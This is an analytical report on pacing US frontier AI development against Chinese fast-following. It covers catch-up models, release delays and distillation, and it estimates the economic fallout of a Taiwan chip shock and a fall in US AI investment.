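ChinaTalk examined the dispute in December 2026, building on proposals from the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought for how the United States might pace AI development. It assumes that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast following. It considers two ways to slow down. One limits what developers can use, for example by capping their compute or restricting the use of AI to do AI research. The other lets them keep building but makes them hold each new model back longer for testing.

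ChinaTalk expects that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. At the growth rate behind IFP's estimate, each halving of American compute would shorten that lead by only about three months. The true lead is about eight and a half months, counting the two months that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased models. If American developers gave up three quarters of their compute, they would still be two months ahead, but the gap between released models would be close to zero. The loss could be smaller, because Chinese developers would have less to copy as the gap narrowed.

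That calculation covers a single cut. If a cap instead held American compute constant while China's doubled every year, the American lead would shrink by roughly another three months each year and disappear in two to three years.

A cap on compute could also slow American developers less than intended. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes an employee of the evaluation organisation METR who attributes much of the recent acceleration to more efficient use of compute. OpenAI has proposed a different measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. By OpenAI's own figures, perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would not have stopped that progress, and Chinese developers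 would have had just as much to copy.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a narrower kind of pacing. The government would decide in advance how much automation of AI research is dangerous and, if developers crossed that threshold, encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. American companies would keep their chips, so the country could reverse the slowdown quickly if China came too close. Fist and colleagues also want to lengthen the American lead beforehand, and they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its risks.

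Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage at nine to one and argues that the US has room to slow down. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies remain separate. If three American developers split the American compute equally, each would still have three times China's pooled total, so pooling would greatly reduce the advantage but not reverse it. Parrack also considers the possibility that export controls fail during a slowdown, which would be more serious because China's total compute would also grow.

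### A leader and a follower

How much China would slow down depends on how much of its progress is its own. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning researchers and Chinese developers' use of American models in their work. They consider a "Domestic-first Plan A", in which American companies slow down together because no deal with China is possible.

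A toy model shows why this division matters. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and it measures progress in months at the frontier's present pace. The leader advances by u each month, while the follower advances by

h + k × gap

Here h is the follower's homegrown rate, and k is how much extra progress it gets from copying for each month that it is behind. A large gap leaves plenty to copy, and a gap of zero leaves nothing. The gap therefore changes each month by

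u − h − k × gap

At the start, u is 1 and the gap is steady at 6.5 months, so the follower must also be advancing by 1 each month. That gives k = (1 − h) / 6.5. If h is 0.8, a fifth of the follower's progress comes from copying and k is about 0.03. If h is 0.4, three fifths comes from copying and k is about 0.09. The table shows how long the follower takes to catch up once the leader slows down.

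| Leader's new pace | All progress homegrown (h = 1) | h = 0.8 | h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 26 months | 52 months | Never; gap settles near 4 months |
| Half | 13 months | 17 months | Never; gap settles near 1 month |
| Complete stop | 6.5 months | 7 months | 10 months |

If the leader slows to half pace and the follower's homegrown rate, h, is 0.8, the follower catches up after about 17 months and then overtakes, since it can still advance at 0.8 with nothing to copy. If h is 0.4, the follower closes most of the gap but can never pass the leader, because it can't match the leader's pace without copying. The leader keeps its lead as long as its pace stays above h.

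Amodei's claim fits a complete stop well, because the follower catches up within seven to ten months whether it copies a little or a lot. But in a partial slowdown, h matters much more than the size of today's lead. A long lead delays when a fast follower overtakes, and a slow follower doesn't overtake at all.

Anyone watching only the capability lag would underestimate how much China had gained. With h at 0.4 and the leader at half pace, the gap shrinks from 6.5 to 2.9 months of progress in the first year. But the leader now takes two calendar months to make one month of progress at the old pace, so the follower's best model still matches what the leader had 5.7 months earlier, and the lag has fallen by less than a month.

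### How fast would China advance alone?

Nobody has measured h well. We can't get it from ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months, which is how far behind China would be without fast following, not how fast it would advance. IFP's calculation holds the ratio of compute fixed, which implies that China advances as fast as the United States from further back. If that were true, and America halved its pace while China kept its own, China would need 26 months to close a 13-month gap.

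Chip supplies suggest a slower pace. If China's own factories add 1.5 million H100e in a year to the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated for April 2026, its compute grows about 1.5-fold. If its algorithms also become 2.8 times as efficient, its effective compute grows 4.3-fold, compared with the 13-fold growth that IFP's estimate implies for the leader. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors gives an h of 0.57. If half of the algorithmic improvement, measured logarithmically, comes from American work, h falls to 0.37. If America slowed to half its pace, it would lose its lead with an h of 0.57 but keep it with an h of 0.37. Both values are rough, partly because a Chinese developer could increase its own training compute faster than the national total grows.

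Some China specialists would attribute a large share of China's progress to its own work. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford shares Kyle Chan's view that Chinese progress involves real innovation. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the gap narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its export controls. Most estimates of the gap are much larger than two or three months. Chinese companies were also smuggling more chips and collecting more output from American models as the gap narrowed, so the narrowing doesn't show that they could have closed it alone.

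AI Under Heaven gives reasons to put the homegrown share lower. It credits Chinese developers with leading research on efficiency but finds that their innovations mostly help them build products that imitate American ones. One of its sources said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT. This suggests that Chinese developers have relied on American companies to show them which direction is worth pursuing. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would get fewer such signals, although they already know about the methods now in use.

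Chinese developers might also change what they do once there is less to copy. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some of them distil from Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast". If American models improved more slowly, that shortcut would save less time and the infrastructure would become a better investment. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers already have an incentive to make China self-reliant in chips and to use compute more efficiently. With the leader at half pace, such changes would only have to raise h from 0.4 to just above 0.5 to reverse the result. Chinese developers could improve data and research within months, but new chip factories take years, so China would have little time to benefit from them during a short slowdown.

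ByteDance may provide some evidence, since its founder has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. If its models fell further behind than those of developers that distil, the difference would roughly show how much copying helps. But ByteDance can still read American research and buy the same training data. MTS Live proposes tracking how much of each non-American release derives from public American models. The rental restrictions of November 2026 and the crackdown on distillation also partly test this, because they take American inputs away from Chinese developers without slowing American developers.

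### Holding new models back

Longer delays before release would affect the two gaps differently. American developers would keep improving their internal models at the same pace, while Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from them. In ChinaTalk's example, fast following is worth six months to China, and American developers hold their models for an extra six months. Chinese developers then lose about six months of new models, so the balance may hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it.

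The toy model can include release delays if copying depends on the gap with released models instead of internal ones. The table shows the gaps in months. It assumes that American developers lengthen their release delay from the present two months to eight, while their own progress continues at full pace.

| Time since the change | Visible gap, h = 0.8 | True gap, h = 0.8 | Visible gap, h = 0.4 | True gap, h = 0.4 |
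|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 6 months | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 9.9 |
| 18 months | 2.7 | 10.7 | 5.0 | 13.0 |
| Long run | 6.5 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 14.5 |

For the first six months, the public sees no new American models, and China seems to almost catch up. The visible gap then reopens because Chinese developers have been working with older material. If Chinese progress were entirely homegrown, the true gap would stay at 8.5 months and the visible gap at half a month. In this model, delays don't shrink the true gap whatever the value of h, so they threaten the American lead less than limits on compute do. They also do less for safety, since capabilities inside the companies keep growing.

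Qian argues that anxiety about losing a race to China influences American decisions more than benchmarks do. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. If Chinese models appeared to be a month behind, politicians might end the policy early by demanding that American developers release everything at once, even while the true gap was growing. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could help by reporting the difference between the apparent and true gaps.

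Holding models back also makes them more valuable to steal. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, puts China about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind a year later, after it steals an American model. A reader cites this scenario in reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, and adds that a shortage of compute slows China's progress after the theft. In the long run of the table above, a successful theft would immediately eliminate a true gap of more than 14 months. The safety of a delay therefore depends on the developers' security, and employees can also take ideas with them when they leave. Abu Baker's proposal, a slowdown of about one month, carries much less risk. Even a complete one-month stop would shorten the lead by less than a month in the toy model.

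Chinese developers could meanwhile keep learning from models already public. OpenAI says that its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1% after it added new defences. ChinaTalk doubts that these defences will be enough. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell the resulting conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding skills. When a programmer uses Claude, it edits files and runs tests on the programmer's own computer, where each action is visible and can become training material.

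### When AI does more of the research

Coding matters more than most skills because AI research is largely software work, so a model that codes well can help build its successor. According to ChinaTalk, coding is also where Chinese developers have probably copied the most from American models. MiniMax's distillation campaign, the largest that Anthropic disclosed in February, concentrated on coding by AI agents. Chinese developers would keep that ability if American developers slowed down, so part of what looks like homegrown Chinese progress in 2027 may come from American models distilled in 2026.

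Parrack expects AI-driven research to favour the United States. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so an advantage in compute increasingly becomes an advantage in speed. This should leave China's homegrown rate of progress well below what American developers could achieve. But pacing could keep American developers from going that fast, since one of the main pacing proposals is to restrict automated research.

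If American developers restricted automation and Chinese developers did not, h could rise as Chinese models became good enough to do more of the work. Suppose the leader is moving at half pace and the gap has settled near one month with h at 0.4. If automation then raised h to 0.6, China would catch up in seven or eight months.

Fist and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but consider it less clear how much this will speed up capability gains. Forecasters can't work that out from past lags between American and Chinese models, because people did most of the research in that period. An American limit on automated research would put the US lead at least risk if it applied only above a threshold that Chinese models were still far from reaching.

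### Would researchers and customers leave?

A slowdown might encourage researchers to move to China, where they could keep working at full speed, but Qian thinks this is unlikely to matter while the slowdown lasts. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, and talent still flows from China to America. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and a shortage of compute limits the experiments their researchers can run. Strict American limits on compute would reduce America's compute advantage, but American developers would lose it only if they gave up most of their chips.

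Qian also doubts that electricity or data would let China take advantage of a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power can't replace advanced chips. Developers in both countries do their early training on much the same internet text, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Later stages of training, which now matter more for frontier models, need specialised data that Chinese developers still often buy.

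Customers can switch to Chinese developers more easily than researchers can. According to Asia Society, four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many companies' models, were Chinese. Low prices already attract these users, and more could switch if American developers released no new models for a while. ChinaTalk expects American developers to lose some revenue in a slowdown but doubts that all of it would go to their Chinese rivals. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because most give their best models away. An American cloud company can host an open-weight Chinese model and keep the customer's money. A Chinese developer that served the new customers itself would need chips that it could otherwise use for training.

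### Would Beijing slow down too?

The Chinese government has so far shown no sign of wanting to slow down, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia but no major Western democracy. President Xi urged countries to embrace open-source AI. Although China prefers its own institutions, it has also cooperated on AI safety by signing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and holding talks with Washington.

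Commentators in the Chinese state press treat the American debate as a way to contain China. Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* notes that Amodei's essay also calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, told the newspaper that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The comment is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if American developers did slow down, because Ma doesn't expect them to.

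Beijing's strategy may make it less eager to push ahead than Americans fear. Astral Codex Ten describes a plan to spend about ten years catching up in chips, accept a modest lag in models meanwhile, and gain an advantage by using AI in robots, drones and factories. A government following this plan would have little reason to spend more on frontier models just because America had slowed, though it might change its mind if the lead came within reach. The description also dates from November 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview made hacking by AI a concern for governments.

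China might slow down for reasons of its own. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the White House's response to Mythos as a de facto licensing system for frontier models, and discusses whether Xi would license a comparable Chinese model, lock it down or let its developer release it. A co-founder of Zhipu predicted in June that China would have a comparable model by the end of 2026. Chinese models already have to pass government safety and content reviews before release, according to Hajdari, so Beijing would not need a new system to delay one. If Beijing instead kept a powerful model secret, the visible gap would overstate the American lead.

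Analysts disagree about what would bring China into an agreement. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that China would be much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States were comfortably ahead. The toy model gives this some support, since a follower with a low homegrown rate gains little by refusing to slow down. But the measures that keep America ahead, such as chip controls, also strengthen Chinese suspicion that safety is a pretext. Webster argues that global rules on AI risk need both countries by definition. An American slowdown could start without China, but if h is above the leader's new pace, the United States would eventually lose its lead unless it reached an agreement or sped up again.

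### What a slowdown would mean for other countries

An American slowdown would affect countries without a frontier developer partly by making Chinese open-weight models more competitive. If American developers delayed their releases by six months, Chinese models would for a time look almost as good to customers in Brazil or Kenya as the American models already available. More governments and companies might then build on Chinese models, and they might not switch back when the delayed American models arrived.

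Limits on compute would slow both countries' models, but with a delay. In the toy model, if the leader moves at half pace, China reaches today's American frontier after seven or eight months, compared with six and a half without a slowdown. The difference is small because the models China needs to copy already exist. The effect is larger for later models. China would reach a level one year of progress beyond today's frontier after 27 months if h is 0.4 and after 21 if h is 0.8, compared with 18.5 without a slowdown.

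A hospital or bank outside the two countries would therefore gain almost no extra time to prepare for an open-weight model as good at hacking as today's best American ones. It would gain three to nine months to prepare for models a year more advanced. Governments elsewhere have little say over when either arrives, and Kumari warns that they could also lose influence over the rules if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race.

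## A shock to chip supply: the Taiwan case

A supply disruption in Taiwan could also force American AI developers to slow down, because most of their chips come from there. As of January 2026, Taiwan supplied 94% of American imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, according to the consultancy Chmura. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that a war, blockade or natural disaster there could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips, The Tribune reports in *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*.

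A halt in Taiwanese production would also hurt makers of cars, phones and machinery worldwide. China's economy would probably suffer more than America's, but American AI developers would lose more of the new compute they expect than Chinese developers would.

### How input-output analysis works

In an input-output table, an analyst divides each industry's purchases from the others by that industry's total output. This gives a matrix, A, which shows how much of each input a dollar of output requires. The table below is an invented example of three countries with one industry each.

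| Input per dollar of output | Chipland | Boardland | Carland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chipland | $0 | $0.30 | $0.01 |
| Circuit boards from Boardland | $0 | $0 | $0.40 |
| Vehicles from Carland | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Carland buys one cent of chips directly for each dollar of vehicles it makes. But it also buys 40 cents of circuit boards, which contain 12 cents of chips (0.40 × $0.30), so its total dependence is 13 cents. Boardland buys 30 times as many chips directly per dollar of output, but its total dependence is only 2.3 times Carland's.

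Real supply chains have many more steps, and the Leontief inverse, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, adds them all up:

(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

Here, I stands for the finished product, A for its direct inputs, A² for the inputs to those inputs, and so on. If Chipland needed ten cents of Carland's vehicles for each dollar of chips, the chain would loop forever, but each round would be smaller than the last, and Carland's total would rise only from 13.0 to 13.2 cents.

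*Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) used global input-output data to show that American dependence on foreign suppliers, and on China in particular, is much larger than ordinary trade figures suggest. Such data often group chips with computers and other electronics, so an analyst can't tell a shortage of chips from a shortage of screens. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* (Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues) used newer OECD tables that treat semiconductors as a separate industry.

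### Why China's economy is more exposed

On 6 October 2026 Epoch AI published a report by its researcher Daniel Carey, who traced chips through input-output tables and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Carey modelled a shock to Taiwanese supply and a decoupling, in which the United States and China cut their economic ties. Input-output tables cover whole industries, so the 2.7 is best read as a comparison of the two economies and doesn't mean that China would lose 2.7 times as much AI compute.

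China's higher exposure is probably due mainly to its factories. It is the world's largest exporter of computing and communications equipment and the leading production hub for cars, according to Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*. Even if Chinese and American factories depended equally on chips, China would be more exposed because factories producing such goods make up more of its economy.

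Official data may also understate American exposure. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) finds that GDP figures miss value that American companies create by designing AI chips that other companies make and sell abroad. A halt in Taiwanese chip production would destroy much of that value too, so estimates based on uncorrected GDP figures will make the United States look safer than it is.

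In a decoupling from China, the United States would be short of cheap parts more than advanced chips. China makes roughly half of the world's printed circuit boards, and losing them would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors, according to *Chained to China* (2025), a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy originates in China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Those purchases are small, but losing even an inexpensive material can stop a factory that depends on it.

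Epoch AI's estimate concerns a loss of chip supply, but some decoupling estimates concern a loss of customers. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposes broad chip restrictions, models how much American chipmakers would lose in sales to China and how that could reduce their research.

### What a war or blockade would cost

In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP, in its first year. It also modelled a blockade without a war and a milder rise in tensions. The table shows the estimated first-year fall in GDP in each scenario. The last column is the Chinese loss divided by the American one.

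| Scenario | World | China | United States | China relative to US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 9.6% | 11% | 6.6% | 1.7 |
| Blockade | 5.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 2.8 |
| Higher tensions | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | About 3 |

The blockade ratio of 2.8 is close to Epoch AI's 2.7, which mildly supports the claim that China is more exposed. The match may be partly coincidence, because Bloomberg Economics also includes tariffs and a financial shock in its estimate.

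Losing Taiwan's production would cut the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips by 62% and of less advanced ones by 31%, based on production capacity in 2024. Bloomberg Economics models the shock by assuming that output in the industries that use these chips falls by about as much, 60% for advanced electronics and 30% for products such as cars. It then uses OECD input-output tables for 2022 to estimate how the damage spreads to other industries, such as metal producers who sell to carmakers.

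In its war scenario, Bloomberg Economics assumes that China also stops exporting its own chips, which make up about a third of the world's supply of older types. Together with disrupted shipping and shortages of materials, this cuts production outside China by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in other chip-using industries. Factories in China lose only 30%, because they keep the chips that China no longer exports. This helps explain why China's loss is 2.8 times that of the US in a blockade but only 1.7 times in a war.

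Bloomberg Economics adds a complete halt to trade between the United States and China, tariffs between China and American allies, damage to shipping, and a financial panic about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. When an industry faces both missing chips and lost exports, the model counts only the larger shock. Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of world output, so a 75% production loss across all of them would directly remove 4% of GDP. More than half of the 9.6% must come from effects on other industries, lost trade and finance.

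Some of the inputs are simple assumptions, such as the 40% fall in Taiwan's GDP, which is based on losses in other modern wars. Bloomberg Economics also models a full year of fighting, although it finds a few months plausible, and it expects a blockade to be broken or lifted much sooner than a year. On the other hand, it leaves out a Chinese ban on critical mineral exports and says that a crash in AI stocks could increase the losses. It considers both war and blockade unlikely, and higher tensions the most likely of its five scenarios.

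Rhodium Group's often-quoted figure of more than $2 trillion for a blockade is much lower than Bloomberg Economics' estimate of 5.3% of world GDP, or almost $6 trillion. Rhodium adds up the business that a blockade would put at risk in a year, rather than estimating lost GDP. Its total includes $1.6 trillion in revenue for companies that use Taiwanese chips and $565 billion of Taiwan's other trade. It leaves out the knock-on effects that input-output tables are meant to capture, and Rhodium calls it a minimum.

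### How far could firms adapt?

The same table can give very different losses, depending on what the analyst assumes happens when an input runs short. Suppose Chipland's output halves. Each dollar of Carland's vehicles then lacks 6.5 cents of chips, so counting only the value of the missing chips gives a loss of 6.5%. But if circuit boards don't work without all their chips, and cars don't work without their boards, Carland's output falls by half. Bloomberg Economics makes this harsher assumption and calls the missing chip a "golden screw".

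This assumption of fixed proportions is reasonable for the first few months, when a carmaker can't redesign its cars around a different chip. Over a year it probably overstates the loss of output, because companies would give scarce chips to their most valuable products. Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, an earlier version of the work, named replacement production, workarounds and inventories as a key uncertainty.

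The OECD study *Shocks in a Highly Interlinked Global Economy* (2024) used a model in which prices change and buyers switch suppliers, and found that most foreign production disruptions barely reduce domestic output. Links between economies tend to dampen shocks. However, manufacturing is much more exposed than services, and several shocks at once can seriously damage particular industries. The general result offers little reassurance about advanced chips, because buyers have few other suppliers to switch to.

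A price-based estimate falls between these approaches. According to ITIF, economists at the US International Trade Commission estimated that a major disruption in Taiwan would raise American logic chip prices by 59%. Some buyers would then drop their orders, leaving more chips for the rest. For example, a toymaker might stop production while a hospital still paid for an expensive scanner.

During the 2021 chip shortage, average car production fell by around 13% in Europe, nearly 20% in Germany and over 25% in Italy, according to Rhodium Group. Taiwan kept producing chips throughout, so these figures show that even a partial shortage can stop assembly lines, but they aren't enough to determine how much a complete halt would cost.

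Old data add further error. Rhodium Group uses an estimate that Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced chips, compared with Bloomberg Economics' 62%. The definitions may differ, but under fixed proportions, using the higher figure would raise the estimated loss in advanced electronics by about half. American investment in computing equipment has also nearly tripled since 2023, to about $400 billion a year, so input-output tables for 2022 leave out most of the AI boom.

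### What a halt would do to AI compute

A halt in chip production would stop the growth of AI compute, but existing chips would keep working until they failed or their owners retired them. The table shows an extreme case in which all AI chip production worldwide stops. It assumes that the computing power of chips sold had been doubling every nine months, the pace since 2024, and sets the initial stock of computing power to 100.

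| Time since the halt | No halt | Halt, owners keep all chips | Halt, owners retire chips after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| 1 year | 250 | 100 | 94 |
| 2 years | 630 | 100 | 84 |
| 3 years | 1,600 | 100 | 60 |

Very little compute would disappear in the first year, because only about 6% of the stock would be more than four years old by then. But the world would already have less than half the compute it had expected. In a shortage, owners would probably keep chips for longer than four years, so the true path should lie between the last two columns.

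AI capability could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithmic efficiency continued to grow 2.8-fold each year, the frontier would advance at about two fifths of the pace implied by IFP's 13-fold growth in effective compute. Developers could also move chips from serving customers to training. But algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers need compute for their experiments.

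### American growth and Chinese rentals

A halt in Taiwan's chip production would stop most American growth in compute but much less of China's, because China now manufactures its own AI chips domestically, as former US official Chris McGuire notes in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

China is more vulnerable to losing compute that it already uses. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* estimates American compute at more than 30 million H100e in October 2026 and Chinese companies' remote use at nearly 1 million. IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. The two estimates of remote use imply a Chinese total of about 4 million H100e. In a war, American and allied governments could cut off remote access within days, and China would lose nearly a quarter of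 its usable compute even if every chip kept running.

The American advantage would then jump from about 7.5:1 to 10:1. After that it would shrink, as long as China's chip factories kept working. They produce about 1.1 million H100e a year at the 2026 rate, or roughly 0.6 million if foreign memory runs out. If the United States got no new chips, its advantage would fall to between 5:1 and 6:1 after three years. To hold the ratio at 10:1, the United States would need 6 to 11 million H100e a year from outside Taiwan, a quarter to a half of Nvidia's expected output for 2026.

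This calculation is rough and may overstate how well China would do. Chinese factories imported about 90 advanced lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025, according to ChinaTalk, and foreign suppliers would probably stop selling and repairing them in a war. The result would also differ if a blockade left Chinese customers' cloud contracts in place, because China would keep its rented compute while American compute still stopped growing. Both countries could also lose existing compute if the fighting reached their data centres, though Bloomberg Economics assumes it would not.

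### Who runs short first

Bloomberg Economics expects ordinary chip inventories to run out within weeks. New AI data centres could keep opening for somewhat longer, because servers already outside Taiwan would still be on their way to customers or waiting for power. Companies with the fewest undelivered chips and the least spare compute would run short first. Anthropic is vulnerable because it rents most of its compute and, according to its prospectus, already has trouble getting enough chips on time.

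Hindustan Times reports that in China, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to hold many advanced Nvidia chips, while smaller developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have far fewer in reserve. Many H200s are also said to be in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them into the mainland.

Countries that have announced data centres but not yet built them would lose most of the compute they expect. Europe has about 1.5 GW of AI compute and known plans for about 21 GW, so a halt in chip supply now would leave more than 90% of that future capacity without chips. India and the United Arab Emirates would have the same problem with their largest sites. Countries that rent compute would face higher prices, and poorer customers would probably lose access before richer ones.

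The length of the disruption depends on the condition of the factories. If they survived a three-month blockade, compute growth would fall at least three months behind, and further if idle plants needed months to restart exports, as Bloomberg Economics thinks they might. If a war destroyed the factories, the disruption would last until new ones were built.

Taiwanese companies committed to large investments abroad under a January 2026 trade agreement with the United States, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. However, production in the United States often costs over 25% more than in Taiwan, according to an article on the forum SemiWiki. Anthropic's prospectus describes efforts to build enough capacity outside Taiwan as still in their "early stages". New logic factories also need packaging plants nearby or in another safe country, because a blockade would stop any chips that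 still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

Forecasters can estimate which countries would stop receiving chips far more easily than which countries' users would lose access to compute. Ordinary input-output tables leave out cross-border cloud rentals, and cloud companies keep their customer lists secret. Analysts also know little about how easily developers can switch between chips.

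## A fall in American AI investment: which economies would feel it

A financial crash might lead American companies to buy fewer chips, whereas a halt in Taiwanese chip production would leave them unable to buy enough. If investors doubted that AI would be profitable, the companies building data centres would cancel orders, and Asian factories would have too few buyers for their chips.

Economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). That averages about 3.6% of American GDP a year, so a 25% fall would remove spending worth 0.9% of GDP. Other countries would lose hardware orders first, and then feel the effects of lower share prices, tighter credit and cancelled data centres.

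### Fewer orders for chips and servers

Much of what American companies spend on AI goes to foreign suppliers. The IMF (2026) found in April that American technology spending grew strongly at the end of 2025, but that its high import content offset the effect on GDP. If spending fell, imports would fall too, so American GDP would fall by less than the spending did, and the suppliers' economies would bear the rest of the loss.

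In the second quarter of 2025 the United States imported about $61 billion of servers, graphics processors and related parts, or 42% of the world total, according to data from the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. About half came from Taiwan, whose sales of these goods to the United States equalled 13.5% of its GDP, six times the share three years earlier. The figure was 4.5% for Mexico, 2.6% for Vietnam and 0.03% for China and Hong Kong. The data tables give no unit for these shares, but percent of GDP fits, since Taiwan's $29.7 billion of sales that quarter would then imply an annual GDP of almost $880 billion, close to its actual size.

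South Korea is missing from this list because the customs categories leave out memory chips sold on their own. Taiwan and South Korea together account for 62% of net trade in AI computing hardware, according to IMF figures reported in *IMF, 韓 성장률 3.3%로 상향* (김, 2026). The IMF expects South Korea's current-account surplus to rise from 6.5% of GDP in 2025 to 18.8% in 2026. South Korean exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier. Growth this fast probably reflects higher prices as well as more chips sold, and prices can fall quickly.

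World trade as a whole has come to depend on these goods. The IMF's chief economist said in *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) that trade in AI goods grew by 29% between 2023 and 2025, while all trade grew by 8.3%. Without AI goods, trade would have grown by 4.6%. If 4.6% is the growth rate of all other trade, AI goods made up about 15% of world trade in 2023 and accounted for just over half of its growth over the next two years.

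The strength of Taiwan and South Korea during the war in the Middle East is no evidence that they could withstand a fall in AI orders. Both countries import most of their energy, and AI orders have offset its higher cost. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) found that AI demand was lifting countries in the technology supply chain while the war weighed on energy importers. By October the IMF expected growth of 10.7% in Taiwan and 3.3% in South Korea for the year.

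The two shocks could also happen together. Economists at Moody's Analytics warn that a long war could end the AI boom by raising energy costs and interest rates, according to Daily Sabah's *World leaders weigh on AI's role as driver of growth, its risks*.

Taiwan and South Korea would lose most from fewer orders for AI hardware. Malaysia, Thailand, Mexico and Vietnam would follow. The IMF raised its growth forecasts for the first three partly because they supply AI hardware, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Germany would lose some sales of chemicals used in the AI supply chain.

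### What a fall in orders would cost Taiwan

A rough estimate of an exporter's direct loss, as a share of its GDP, is

loss = s × f × v

where s is its AI-related sales to the United States as a share of GDP, f is the fall in those orders, and v is the part of the sales value that the exporter adds itself rather than importing as components.

A fall of 25% is a reasonable assumption, because world trade in the same categories fell by that much between late 2021 and early 2023, when demand for ordinary computers slumped after the pandemic. Taiwan would lose 3.4% of GDP (13.5% × 0.25) if it adds all the value itself, and 1.7% if imported parts make up half the price.

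| Exporter | Sales to the US, % of GDP, second quarter of 2025 | Loss if all value is domestic | Loss if half is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 13.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Mexico | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Vietnam | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| China and Hong Kong | 0.03 | 0.01 | Less than 0.01 |

Mexico probably adds much less than half, because its factories assemble servers largely from imported parts. If it adds a fifth, its loss is 0.2% of GDP.

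The estimate also depends on the quarter chosen. Taiwan's sales averaged 8.9% of GDP over the four quarters to June 2025, and using that average would lower its maximum loss from 3.4% to 2.2%. But AI trade has grown a lot since then, so both figures may now be too low.

The calculation leaves out sales to other countries, which were worth another 9.4% of Taiwan's GDP. Some of those goods may reach the United States inside finished servers. The calculation also excludes the fall in demand within Taiwan when chipmakers postpone new factories and their workers spend less.

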